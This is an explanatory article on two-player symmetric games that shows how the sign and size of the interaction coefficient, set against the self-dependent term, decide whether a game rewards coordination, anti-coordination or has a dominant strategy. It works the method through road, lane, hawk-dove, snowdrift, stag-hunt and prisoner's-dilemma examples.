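# Coordination and anti-coordination games: how the sign and size of the interaction term set the players' incentives

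## Background: payoffs, best replies and the reward for matching or differing

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. In a coordination game, each player does best by choosing the same thing as the other, as when two people who want to talk must settle on a language. In an anti-coordination game, each does best by choosing something different, as when campers looking for firewood gain by searching in different directions. Economists and philosophers have used such games to explain conventions, and biologists to explain why animals of one species so rarely fight to the death.

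The simplest version has two players who each choose between the same two strategies, A and B. The game is symmetric, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on their own choice and the other player's, not on who the player is. Four numbers therefore describe the whole game.

| | the other plays A | the other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| a player who chooses A earns | a | b |
| a player who chooses B earns | c | d |

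These numbers, called payoffs, measure how good each outcome is for the player, whether in money, time saved or, in biology, offspring. The same table applies to both players, so if one plays A and the other plays B, the A player earns b and the B player earns c.

### Best replies and equilibria

A player chooses the row, and the other player's choice determines the column. She therefore compares payoffs within a column, a with c if the other plays A and b with d if the other plays B. The strategy with the larger payoff in a column is the best reply to that choice. The difference between a and b may greatly affect how well she does, but it is no reason to choose one row over the other.

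One strategy strictly dominates the other when it is the only best reply to each of the partner's choices. The famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes with two robbers whom the police invite to confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five years, and if neither does, each serves two years for car theft. With A for refusing and B for confessing, the encyclopedia's scores are a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 2. Confessing earns 4 instead of 3 against a partner who refuses, and 2 instead of 0 against a partner who confesses. Both therefore confess and earn 2 each, although both would have earned 3 if neither had confessed.

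Where neither strategy dominates, a player needs some idea of what the other will do. The standard concept for such cases is the equilibrium point, which Nash (1950) defined in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* as a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. No player can then gain by changing strategy alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, in which a player picks at random with fixed probabilities and judges the result by its average payoff. An equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, a pure one in which both players confess.

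### The road and the narrow lane

One example in David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) is the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Drivers care little whether they keep left or right, provided that the others do the same. Let A be keeping left and B keeping right, with a payoff of 1 for passing safely and 0 for a collision, so that a = d = 1 and b = c = 0. Each driver's best reply is to match the other, so both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. If one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, either would gain by switching, so the two mismatched outcomes are not equilibria.

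There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver tosses a fair coin. Against someone who tosses a coin, left and right both earn 1/2 on average, so neither driver has a reason to do anything else, although they collide half the time. The same pattern holds across the whole class of games. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, define a coordination game by the inequalities a > c and d > b, and every such game has two pure equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B), and a mixed one in which each player chooses A with probability

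x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

At this probability A and B earn the same. The matching outcomes need not be equally good. In another of the encyclopedia's games, each player gets 10 if both choose one option, 1 if both choose the other and nothing if they mismatch. Both matches are equilibria, but x* is only 1/11, so a player should choose the better option whenever she thinks the other player is more than 1/11 likely to choose it. Lewis used this required confidence to measure how hard it is to bring people to a given equilibrium.

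Two drivers who meet in a lane wide enough for one car have the opposite problem, because one must back into a passing place so that the other can drive on. Let A be driving on and B giving way. If both drive on, they block each other and earn 0. If both give way, they wait and earn 1. If only one gives way, that driver earns 2 and the one who drives on earns 4. So a = 0, b = 4, c = 2 and d = 1. The best reply to a driver who drives on is to give way, since 2 is more than 0, and the best reply to a driver who gives way is to drive on, since 4 is more than 1. The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which the drivers do different things.

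This is an anti-coordination game, with both inequalities reversed: c > a and b > d. The formula for x* still applies and gives 3/5. If each driver goes with that probability, they block each other in 9 meetings out of 25 and both wait in 4 out of 25. Each earns 1.6 on average, less than the 2 a driver gets by always giving way to someone who always goes. The better outcomes are harder to reach here than on the road, because each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other backs up, and the table gives no reason to choose one driver over the other.

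Lewis argued that any combination of actions is uniform under some description, and he called the difference between matching and differing "spurious". In one of his cases, a telephone call cuts off, and one person must ring back while the other waits. The two must do different things if the options are "ring back" and "wait". But if the options are "ring back if you made the original call" and "ring back if you did not", the same two equilibria consist of both people doing the same thing. Matching can also be redescribed as differing, since two oncoming cars that both keep left are on opposite sides of the road by the compass.

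The argument is correct, but the new names help only players who know which of them made the call. Two players with nothing to tell them apart cannot follow a rule that mentions their roles. A driver can follow "keep left" without knowing which way anyone is heading. Either player can likewise follow "ring back" without knowing who made the call, and with the options described this way, the telephone problem rewards differing. Whether a game counts as coordination or anti-coordination therefore depends on a list of options that every player can act on in the same way. In a symmetric game, the options labelled A and B form that list.

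### From two players to a population

Lewis took the idea of a coordination game from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) placed games on a spectrum from pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to pure coordination, where the players' interests coincide. Lewis wanted to answer the philosopher W. V. Quine's objection that language cannot rest on agreed conventions because people would have needed a language to agree on them. An equilibrium can last without any agreement if everyone expects everyone else to keep to it. David Hume had made the same point in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells his example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything.

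Interest in games that reward players for differing owes much to biology. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* why male snakes wrestle without using their fangs and why deer do not attack a rival's exposed flank. They simulated contests among five fighting strategies, including "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, and "Mouse", which retreats at the first sign of danger. Mouse earned more than any other strategy against Hawk, and Hawk earned far more against Mouse than another Mouse did. Maynard Smith recalled in the Web of Stories interview *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory* that he was in Chicago during the Vietnam War when he devised the two-strategy game biologists now call hawk–dove.

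Animals do not work out what a clever opponent will do. In the biological theory, "natural selection replaces reason" (Maynard Smith, 1989, *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*). The payoff table therefore needs an interpretation that does not depend on two calculating players. Nash had already given one in his 1950 doctoral thesis, where he described a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium in which large numbers of people play the game repeatedly. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) point out in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that he did not include it in any other publication.

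Suppose that the members of a large population meet in pairs at random, and let x be the share who play A. Any player then meets an A player with probability x and a B player with probability 1 − x, so a strategy's payoff is an average over opponents:

- A earns xa + (1 − x)b.
- B earns xc + (1 − x)d.

If 70 per cent of the drivers in the lanes of some district always drive on, driving on earns 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and giving way earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, so a newcomer should give way. If only half always drive on, driving on earns 2 and giving way earns 1.5, so the newcomer should drive on. At 60 per cent both earn 1.6. These shares match the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium of the two-player game, but here three drivers in five always drive on and two always give way, so no individual driver randomises. Numbers have the opposite effect when drivers choose which side of the road to keep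 to, because each side earns more as more drivers use it. Where 70 per cent keep left, keeping left earns 0.7 and keeping right earns 0.3, so the newcomer should keep left too.

Maynard Smith and Price read their own table this way. In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk, so only the Hawk column matters. Using these averages assumes that the population is so large that one player's choice does not noticeably change x, and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The second assumption is false for people who deal mostly with their neighbours.

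### Coordination and cooperation

In everyday speech, coordination and cooperation overlap in meaning, but game theory separates them. Whether players want to match depends on their best replies, while cooperation means lowering one's own payoff to raise someone else's. If the partner refuses to confess, a prisoner who also refuses gives up 1 point and raises the partner's payoff by 3. If the partner confesses, a prisoner who refuses gives up 2 points and raises the partner's payoff by 2. A driver who keeps to the side that everyone else uses gives up nothing. Backing up in the narrow lane may look courteous, but a driver who does so for someone who insists on driving on also gives up nothing, because backing up gives the higher payoff.

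Lewis called an outcome a coordination equilibrium if no one would have been better off had any single player, oneself or another, acted differently. Two drivers both keeping left is a coordination equilibrium, but two prisoners both confessing is not, because each would have been better off had the other refused. Drivers end up on different sides of the road only because they guess wrong about each other, whereas each prisoner would be tempted to confess even if he knew exactly what the other was going to do.

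### Two senses of "coordination"

Game theorists themselves use "coordination" in two senses. One applies to a whole game and goes by its best replies, as in the inequalities above. The other applies to a single component of the payoffs. Subtracting the average payoff of B from that of A gives A's advantage in a population:

(b − d) + x(a − b − c + d).

The coefficient of x is the rate at which A's advantage changes as more people play A, and a quarter of it is the coordination coefficient, κ. As a strategy becomes more common, its advantage over its rival grows if κ is positive and shrinks if κ is negative. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (Szabó and Borsos, 2015) treats the sign of the coordination component's coefficient as showing whether coordination or anti-coordination is "built into the game", and its absolute value as the strength of that interaction.

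Every coordination game has a positive κ, since adding a > c to d > b gives a + d > b + c. By the same reasoning, every anti-coordination game has a negative κ. But a game can have a positive or negative κ without being either type. With the encyclopedia's scores, the prisoner's dilemma has κ = (3 − 0 − 4 + 2)/4 = 1/4. Confessing scores 2 points more than refusing against a confessor but only 1 point more against a refuser. Refusing therefore loses less against a refuser, which is a reward for matching, but one too small to make refusing the best reply. If the score for confessing alone rises from 4 to 5, the margin is 2 points either way and κ is zero. If it rises to 6, κ is −1/4. Confessing remains the best reply in each case. Xia and colleagues note that, in the prisoner's dilemma generally, a − b − c + d can be positive, negative or zero while B remains the best reply.

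The disagreement is possible because best replies depend only on which payoff in a column is larger, whereas κ also depends on how much larger it is. The encyclopedia's scores only rank the four outcomes, and any other scores in the same order would describe the prisoners' preferences equally well, so the ranking alone cannot determine the sign of κ. Payoffs whose differences are meaningful can determine it. For example, if every year in prison is equally bad, the payoffs are a = −2, b = −10, c = 0 and d = −5, and κ is 3/4.

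## How the coordination coefficient is computed

A's advantage over B changes at the rate a − b − c + d as A spreads through a population, and the coordination coefficient κ is a quarter of that rate. The quarter comes from splitting the payoff table into four parts, only one of which depends jointly on the two players' choices.

### Splitting the table into four parts

Let s stand for a player's own choice, +1 for A and −1 for B, and let s′ stand for the other player's choice in the same way. The product s·s′ is then +1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ. Every payoff table with two strategies fits the formula

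payoff = m + h·s + g·s′ + κ·s·s′,

where m is a constant and the last term is the interaction term. Each of the four outcomes supplies one equation:

- a = m + h + g + κ
- b = m + h − g − κ
- c = m − h + g − κ
- d = m − h − g + κ

Adding the equations for a and d gives 2m + 2κ, because h and g cancel. Adding those for b and c gives 2m − 2κ. The difference between the two sums is 4κ, and similar sums give the other three numbers:

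- m = (a + b + c + d)/4
- h = (a + b − c − d)/4
- g = (a − b + c − d)/4
- κ = (a − b − c + d)/4

Every table therefore splits in exactly one way. In the narrow lane, where a = 0, b = 4, c = 2 and d = 1, the values are m = 7/4, h = 1/4, g = −3/4 and κ = −5/4. Putting these values back into the formula gives the original table. For example, a driver who drives on while the other gives way has s = +1 and s′ = −1 and earns 7/4 + 1/4 + 3/4 + 5/4 = 4.

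Changing s from −1 to +1 raises the h term by 2h, so driving on earns 1/2 more than giving way, averaged over the other driver's two choices. Averaged over a player's own two choices, an oncoming driver who drives on lowers that player's payoff by 3/2. The interaction term adds 5/4 when the drivers act differently and subtracts 5/4 when they act the same. When drivers choose a side of the road, by contrast, m and κ are both 1/2 and h and g are zero, so apart from the constant, the payoff consists only of a reward for matching.

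Szabó and Borsos write the same split as a sum of four basis matrices, which are payoff tables of +1s and −1s. Each row below lists the entries of one matrix.

| basis matrix | A against A | A against B | B against A | B against B | its coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | m |
| cross-dependent | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | g |
| self-dependent | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | h |
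| coordination | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | κ |

Multiplying any two of these rows entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero, so the matrices are orthogonal and no mixture of three can reproduce any of the fourth. The coefficient of each matrix is the sum of the game's payoffs, each multiplied by the matching entry in that matrix's row, divided by 4. A player's income depends only on the other player's choice in a purely cross-dependent game, and only on her own choice in a purely self-dependent game. Only the coordination matrix makes the value of one player's choice depend on the other's, so Szabó and Borsos read the type of interaction from the sign of κ and its strength from the absolute value.

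A similar interaction appears in the Ising model of a magnet, where each atom has a spin that points up or down. Neighbouring spins tend either to line up, as in a ferromagnet, or to oppose each other, as in an antiferromagnet. *Four classes of interactions for evolutionary games* (Szabó, Bodó and colleagues, 2015) compares positive κ with the ferromagnet and negative κ with the antiferromagnet. The lecture slides *Decomposition of games* call the κ part "the real pair interaction" and compare h to an external magnetic field, which pushes every spin the same way whatever its neighbours do.

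### A difference of differences

The formula for κ makes more sense after some regrouping:

4κ = (a − c) − (b − d).

The first bracket is what a player gains by choosing A instead of B when the other plays A, and the second is what she gains by the same choice when the other plays B. So 4κ is the change in her incentive to play A when the opponent moves from B to A. In the lane, driving on gains 3 against a driver who gives way and loses 2 against one who drives on, so the incentive falls by 5 and κ is −5/4. In the encyclopedia's prisoner's dilemma, the incentive to refuse rises by 1, so κ is 1/4, although the incentive never becomes positive.

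The two incentives are 2h + 2κ and 2h − 2κ. Their average depends only on h, and the gap between them depends only on κ. Measuring that gap requires all four payoffs. For example, knowing that two drivers do better when both give way than when both drive on doesn't determine the sign of κ.

Grouping the payoffs by row, as (a − b) − (c − d), gives the same number. The first bracket is now the change in payoff for a player who plays A when the other player switches from B to A, and the second is the change for a player who plays B. When the oncoming driver switches from giving way to driving on, a driver who drives on loses 4 and a driver who gives way gains 1, so the coefficient is again −4 − 1 = −5.

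In a large population where a share x plays A, the average value of s′ is 2x − 1, so A's advantage over B is 2h + 2κ(2x − 1). This advantage is zero at x* = 1/2 − h/(2κ). For the lane, x* = 1/2 + 1/10 = 3/5, the same mixed point as before.

### What changes κ and what does not

Suppose a council pays 3 points to every driver who meets someone driving on, whatever the recipient does. This adds 3 to the first column, so the payoffs become a = 3, b = 4, c = 5 and d = 1. Both m and g rise by 3/2, but h, κ and the best replies stay the same. Adding a constant to a column never changes κ, because a and c have opposite signs in the formula, as do b and d.

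A constant added to a row also cancels out of κ, but it changes h. If the council instead fines every driver 4 points for driving on, a becomes −4 and b becomes 0. κ is still −5/4, but h falls from 1/4 to −7/4, and giving way becomes the best reply whatever the other driver does. A fine or subsidy that does not depend on the other player's choice therefore cannot create or remove a reward for matching, even where it changes what people do. To alter κ, a policy must change the payoff to an action by an amount that depends on what the other player does. A fine for blocking the lane would do this if it applied only when both drove on.

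Swapping the labels A and B for both players exchanges a with d and b with c, which reverses the signs of h and g and leaves κ unchanged. Swapping them for only one player reverses the sign of κ, which corresponds to Lewis's point that matching can be redescribed as differing.

κ also survives an exchange of the players' payoffs. If each driver cared only about the other's result, b and c would change places, and h and g with them, but κ would remain −5/4. Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues (2021), in *Classification by decomposition*, discuss the equilibria of such tables under the name "altruistic equilibrium". The interaction term is the same for both players in every outcome, so a selfish player and a perfectly unselfish one face the same reward for matching. They differ in what else they take into account.

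Changing the unit of payoff rescales κ. If the lane payoffs are minutes saved, expressing them in seconds changes κ from −5/4 to −75. The size of κ therefore shows whether the interaction is strong only when compared with something in the same unit, such as h. Multiplying all payoffs by a negative number turns a reward for matching into a reward for differing.

Authors use different divisors. Szabó and Borsos divide a − b − c + d by 4, the convention here, so that the interaction term is exactly +κ or −κ. *Decomposition of games* divides by 2, because its basis matrices have entries of +1/2 and −1/2. This makes the change from payoffs to coefficients a rotation, which preserves the sum of squares. In the lane, the squared payoffs (0 + 16 + 4 + 1) and the squared coefficients (12.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 6.25) both add up to 21. Other authors do not divide at all, as in the denominator of the mixed-point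 formula that Xia and colleagues use. The lane's coefficient is thus −5/4, −5/2 or −5, depending on the source.

The sign can also differ between papers. For example, *Decompositions of two player games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2011) uses a basis matrix with −1 for matching and +1 for differing, so a positive coefficient there indicates a reward for differing. A quick way to check a paper's convention is to apply its formula to the choice of a side of the road, with payoffs of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise. The result is 1/2 with the convention here, 1 with a divisor of 2, and 2 with no divisor. A negative result means that the signs of the basis matrix are reversed.

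### The donation game

The donation game has no interaction term. Each player can either give the other a benefit at a smaller cost to themselves or do nothing. If A is giving, then a is the benefit minus the cost, b is minus the cost, c is the benefit and d is zero. The benefit and the cost both cancel in a − b − c + d, so κ is zero. The other coefficients are h = −cost/2 and g = benefit/2. A gift lowers the giver's payoff by the cost and raises the receiver's by the benefit, whether or not the receiver also gives, so the payoffs are additive.

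The incentive to give is therefore the same however many others give. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that when N players meet at random, givers earn less than non-givers by the cost plus benefit/(N − 1). The benefit/(N − 1) term arises because a giver cannot meet herself and so meets slightly fewer givers than a non-giver does. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and 100 players, the gap is about 1.03.

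Game theorists call the condition a + d = b + c "equal gains from switching", a name that goes back to Nowak and Sigmund's *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1990). A player who switches from giving to not giving gains c − a against a giver and d − b against a non-giver, and these gains are equal exactly when κ is zero. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) adds this condition to the usual ones for a prisoner's dilemma and mentions the donation game as a common example.

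Every symmetric two-strategy game with κ = 0 is a donation game plus a fixed amount for each player, if the cost and benefit are allowed to be negative. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 2, each prisoner starts with 2 points, and a prisoner who refuses to confess loses 2 points and gives the partner 3.

Hawk–dove cannot take this form. In the usual version, two hawks fight and each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury, a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves share it. If A is hawk, a is half of the prize minus half of the injury, b is the prize, c is zero and d is half of the prize. The prize cancels out of the formula, leaving κ equal to minus one eighth of the injury, so κ is zero only if fighting is harmless. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* proves by a related argument that hawk–dove with averaged payoffs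 cannot match an additive prisoner's dilemma, since the payoff difference between the two strategies would have to be the same against either opponent.

### Synergy in biology

Biologists arrived at the same quantity by asking how natural selection can favour an animal that helps others at its own expense. The standard answer, Hamilton's rule, is that selection favours helping if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the genetic relatedness of the two animals, exceeds the cost to the helper. This simple form has one cost and one benefit, so it fits additive payoffs.

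Queller (1985), in *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour*, showed that Hamilton's rule fails when effects are synergistic and that additional coefficients can correct it. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* illustrates synergy with two hunters who together are more, or less, than twice as good as one. *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* gives a payoff table in which two animals that both help each receive the benefit minus the cost, plus a further amount that may be positive or negative. The other three payoffs are those of the donation game, where a − b − c + d is zero, so the further amount equals a − b − c + d in the new table, or 4κ.

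Suppose that helping costs 2, being helped is worth 3, and two helpers each get 1 extra. Then a = 2, b = −2, c = 3 and d = 0, so κ = 1/4. The cost of helping now depends on the partner. It is 2 if the partner does not help and 1 if the partner does, and the average, 3/2, equals −2h. A helpful partner is worth 3 to an animal that does not help and 4 to one that does, and the average, 7/2, equals 2g.

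*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) uses these averages. It assumes weak selection and splits the synergy equally between the two animals, subtracting half from the helper's cost and adding half to the recipient's benefit. In the example, the cost becomes 3/2 and the benefit 7/2. The paper's condition for helping to prevail in the long run has the form of Hamilton's rule with these two numbers, plus further terms for populations that mix only a little. Queller preferred to keep synergy separate. His chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) gives a longer rule in which the "deviation from additivity" has its own term, multiplied by a coefficient of synergism.

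Whether synergy violates Hamilton's rule depends largely on how cost and benefit are defined. If they are fixed entries in a payoff table, any nonzero κ leaves a remainder, and the rule needs a third term. Defining them as average effects can absorb the remainder, but they may then vary with how common helping is. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* gives examples in which helpers meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. When the benefit was proportional to the share of helpers in the group, helpers' average fitness was 0.16 higher than non-helpers', both when helpers were very rare and when nearly everyone helped. With the same grouping, a slightly higher cost and a benefit that grew with the square of the share, helpers' average fitness was 0.33 lower than non-helpers' when helpers were rare and 0.45 higher when they were common. In another example, where each additional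 helper added less benefit than the one before, the rule failed at an equilibrium in which 47 per cent of the population helped.

### Other ways of splitting a game

Several other decompositions are in use, and some do not separate κ from other terms. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) divides any finite game into nonstrategic, potential and harmonic parts. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) uses four parts, including a "normalized" common-interest game. Böörs and colleagues use only two, a common-interest game and a zero-sum game. For a symmetric game with two strategies, the three methods sort the coefficients as follows.

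| parts | what each part contains | κ on its own? |
|---|---|---|
| nonstrategic; potential; harmonic | m and g; h and κ; nothing | no |
| nonstrategic; dominant-strategy; normalized common-interest; normalized zero-sum | m and g; h; κ; nothing | yes |
| common-interest; zero-sum | m, h + g and κ; h − g | no |

Candogan and colleagues first subtract each column's average, since a player cannot influence which column she is in. In the lane, the column averages are 1 and 5/2, which leaves −1 and 3/2 for driving on and 1 and −3/2 for giving way. They then ask whether the game has a potential, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. The lane game has one. By Szabó and Borsos's formula, it equals 2h + κ = −3/4 if both drive on, −κ = 5/4 if one does, and −2h + κ = −7/4 if neither does. If both are driving on and one gives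 way instead, that driver gains 2, and the potential also rises by 2, from −3/4 to 5/4.

The harmonic part contains what a potential function cannot capture, which is cycles in which players can keep gaining by switching forever. Matching pennies has such a cycle because one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Symmetric two-strategy games have none. If the two drivers start from both driving on and take turns switching until they are back where they began, their gains are 2, −3, 3 and −2, which add up to zero. The method therefore puts h and κ in the same part. It doesn't need to separate them, because its purpose is to measure how far a game is from the nearest potential game and use that distance to locate approximate equilibria.

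Hwang and Rey-Bellet's common-interest part isolates κ because it is normalized, meaning that for each choice by the other player, a player's payoffs from her own options add up to zero. Since the players also get the same payoff in every outcome, both the rows and the columns of the table must add up to zero. With two strategies, this leaves one free number. If the top left entry is κ, its neighbours must be −κ, and the remaining entry must be κ. Hwang and Rey-Bellet take an equivalent formula from the economist William Sandholm, in which κ equals the payoff a, minus the average of its row, minus the average of its column, plus the average of the whole table. For the lane this is 0 − 2 − 1 + 7/4 = −5/4.

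The 2011 paper by the same two authors also shows that a symmetric two-strategy game has the same incentives as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, exactly when it has no interaction term (κ = 0). In the prisoner's dilemma with c = 5, for example, we can subtract 3 from the first column and 2 from the second. Two refusers then get 0 each, as do two confessors, and a lone confessor wins 2 points from the other prisoner. This leaves the prisoners' incentives unchanged but removes their common interest in refusing, which came entirely from the column averages. However, the paper's introduction incorrectly equates the games that are both potential and zero-sum in this sense with the games that have a dominant strategy. With the encyclopedia's scores, confessing is dominant even though κ is 1/4.

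Böörs and colleagues take the average of the two players' payoffs in each outcome as the common-interest part and half the difference as the zero-sum part. Since both players receive the same interaction term, κ always falls in the common-interest part, but that part can also include incentives unrelated to matching. In a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the common-interest part is 2 if both give, 1 if one gives and 0 if neither does. The players share an interest in giving, but the payoffs don't reward them for making the same choice. The method was designed to study the conflict between common interest and self-interest.

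κ can still be recovered from their variables. They measure how the common-interest part changes from both players playing A to one playing A, and then from one to neither. The second change minus the first is 4κ. The boundary where the two changes are equal divides prisoner's dilemmas into two kinds, though it doesn't separate any of the standard games. Suppose the players meet repeatedly and both are defecting. A player who proposes cooperation by cooperating first gives up d − b, and one who accepts by not exploiting the proposal gives up c − a. When κ is positive, the proposer gives up more. For example, with a = 4, b = −1, c = 5 and d = 1, the proposer gives up 2 and the accepter 1. When κ is negative, the accepter gives up more. With a = 3, b = −1, c = 5 and d = 0, the proposer gives up 1 and the accepter 2. Böörs and colleagues found no earlier discussion of this distinction and left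 open whether it affects how people play.

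## When the sign decides the type of game and when it does not

In a prisoner's dilemma with a positive κ, the payoffs reward matching, but neither player has a reason to match. The best replies depend on how κ compares with h, the part of one strategy's advantage over the other that does not depend on what the other player does.

### Comparing κ with h

A player's incentive to choose A instead of B is a − c = 2(h + κ) if the other player chooses A, and b − d = 2(h − κ) if the other chooses B. The signs of these two incentives give the type of game:

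- **Coordination.** If a − c is positive and b − d is negative, each strategy is the best reply to itself. This requires κ > −h and κ > h, so κ must be greater than the absolute value of h.
- **Anti-coordination.** If a − c is negative and b − d is positive, each strategy is the best reply to the other. This requires κ < −h and κ < h, so κ must be negative and larger in size than h.
- **Dominance.** If both incentives are positive, A is the best reply to everything, and if both are negative, B is. In either case h is larger in size than κ.

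The sign of κ therefore decides the type of game only if κ is larger than h in absolute value. If h is larger, its sign determines which strategy dominates, and the sign of κ determines only whether that strategy's advantage is greater when the other player chooses A or B. If the two are equal in absolute value, one incentive is zero and the game lies on the border between two types.

The mixed point x* = 1/2 − h/(2κ) gives the same condition, because it lies between 0 and 1 only if κ is larger in size than h. With the encyclopedia's scores for the prisoner's dilemma, h is −3/4 and κ is 1/4, so x* is 2, which is outside that range. The gap between the scores for confessing and refusing narrows as more prisoners refuse, but confessing still scores higher even when all of them refuse.

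### Five games compared

Two hunters can each hunt a stag, which takes both to catch, or hares, which one person can catch alone. If both hunt the stag, each earns 4. A hunter who hunts the stag alone earns nothing. A hunter who hunts hares earns 3 if the other hunts the stag, but 2 if they compete for the same hares. If A means hunting the stag, this is a stag hunt with payoffs (a, b, c, d) = (4, 0, 3, 2).

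The table lists it alongside two versions of hawk–dove, where A means playing hawk, and two prisoner's dilemmas, where A means cooperating (for the prisoners, refusing to confess).

| game | a | b | c | d | h | g | κ | type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | coordination |
| hawk–dove, prize 2, injury 6 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 | anti-coordination |
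| hawk–dove, prize 4, injury 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 | dominance (hawk) |
| prisoner's dilemma, c = 1.2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.175 | 0.675 | 0.075 | dominance (defect) |
| prisoner's dilemma, c = 1.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.175 | 0.675 | −0.075 | dominance (defect) |

The stag hunt and the hawk–dove game with the smaller prize have the same h, and their κ differs only in sign. Switching from B to A gains 1 against A and loses 2 against B in the stag hunt, while in hawk–dove it loses 2 against A and gains 1 against B. κ is larger in magnitude than h in both games, so its sign decides the type of game. The two prisoner's dilemmas also have the same h and opposite signs of κ, but h is more than twice the size of κ, so defecting is the best reply in both games whatever the other player does.

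In hawk–dove, κ is −C/8 for an injury C, whatever the prize V. The prize does affect the other coefficient:

h = ((V − C)/2 + V − 0 − V/2)/4 = V/4 − C/8.

With an injury of 6, κ is −0.75 whatever the prize. h rises from −0.5 at a prize of 1 to 0.75 at a prize of 6, and with larger prizes it outweighs κ. Hawk–dove is therefore an anti-coordination game only if the prize is smaller than the injury. When the prize is larger, fighting is better than yielding even against another hawk, so hawk dominates although κ is still negative. With a prize of 4 and an injury of 2, two hawks earn 1 each and two doves would earn 2 each, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

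### Clearing the snow

Biologists also call hawk–dove the snowdrift game. *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (Sasaki and Okada, 2015) describes residents whose shared front porch is blocked by snow. Someone has to shovel, and each resident would prefer that someone else do it.

Suppose one person's shovelling is worth 4 to each of two residents and a second person's help is worth 1 more to each. Let A be shovelling, and let the effort lower the shoveller's payoff by 2. Then a = 5 − 2 = 3, b = 4 − 2 = 2, c = 4 and d = 0. Each resident's best reply is to shovel if the other stays indoors and to stay indoors if the other shovels. Here κ = −0.75 and h = 0.25.

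The effort cancels out of κ because it lowers a and b equally, so κ is a quarter of the second person's contribution minus the first's, (1 − 4)/4 = −0.75. Diminishing returns to joint effort therefore make κ negative, which agrees with Sasaki and Okada's finding that a snowdrift game needs a benefit that grows more and more slowly. Increasing returns make κ positive; if one person could barely shift the snow, adding 1, and a second person added 4, κ would be 0.75.

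With diminishing returns of this size, κ stays at −0.75 as the effort changes, but the type of game does not:

| cost of shovelling | both shovel | shovel alone | stay in while the other shovels | neither shovels | h | best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | always shovel |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | do the opposite |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 0 | −1 | always stay in |

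The residents face a snowdrift game only if the cost of shovelling is between 1, which is what the second person adds, and 4, which is what the first person adds. At a cost of 4.5 they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would be better off if both shovelled but neither gains by shovelling alone. With increasing returns of the same size, a cost between 1 and 4 gives a stag hunt.

### A map of the games

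Researchers who study cooperation usually write the four payoffs as R, the reward for mutual cooperation; S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector; T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; and P, the punishment for mutual defection. If A is cooperating, these are a, b, c and d in that order. If R is greater than P, subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P makes R equal to 1 and P equal to 0 without changing anyone's best reply. Only T and S still vary, so each such game can be plotted as a point on a plane.

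On this plane, cooperating instead of defecting gains 1 − T against a cooperator and S against a defector. The lines T = 1 and S = 0 therefore separate the types of game, while

κ = (1 − T − S)/4 and h = (1 + S − T)/4.

The table gives κ at sixteen points on the map, with T increasing to the right and S increasing upwards.

| | T = 0.25 | T = 0.75 | T = 1.25 | T = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S = 0.75** | harmony, 0 | harmony, −0.125 | snowdrift, −0.25 | snowdrift, −0.375 |
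| **S = 0.25** | harmony, 0.125 | harmony, 0 | snowdrift, −0.125 | snowdrift, −0.25 |
| **S = −0.25** | stag hunt, 0.25 | stag hunt, 0.125 | prisoner's dilemma, 0 | prisoner's dilemma, −0.125 |
| **S = −0.75** | stag hunt, 0.375 | stag hunt, 0.25 | prisoner's dilemma, 0.125 | prisoner's dilemma, 0 |

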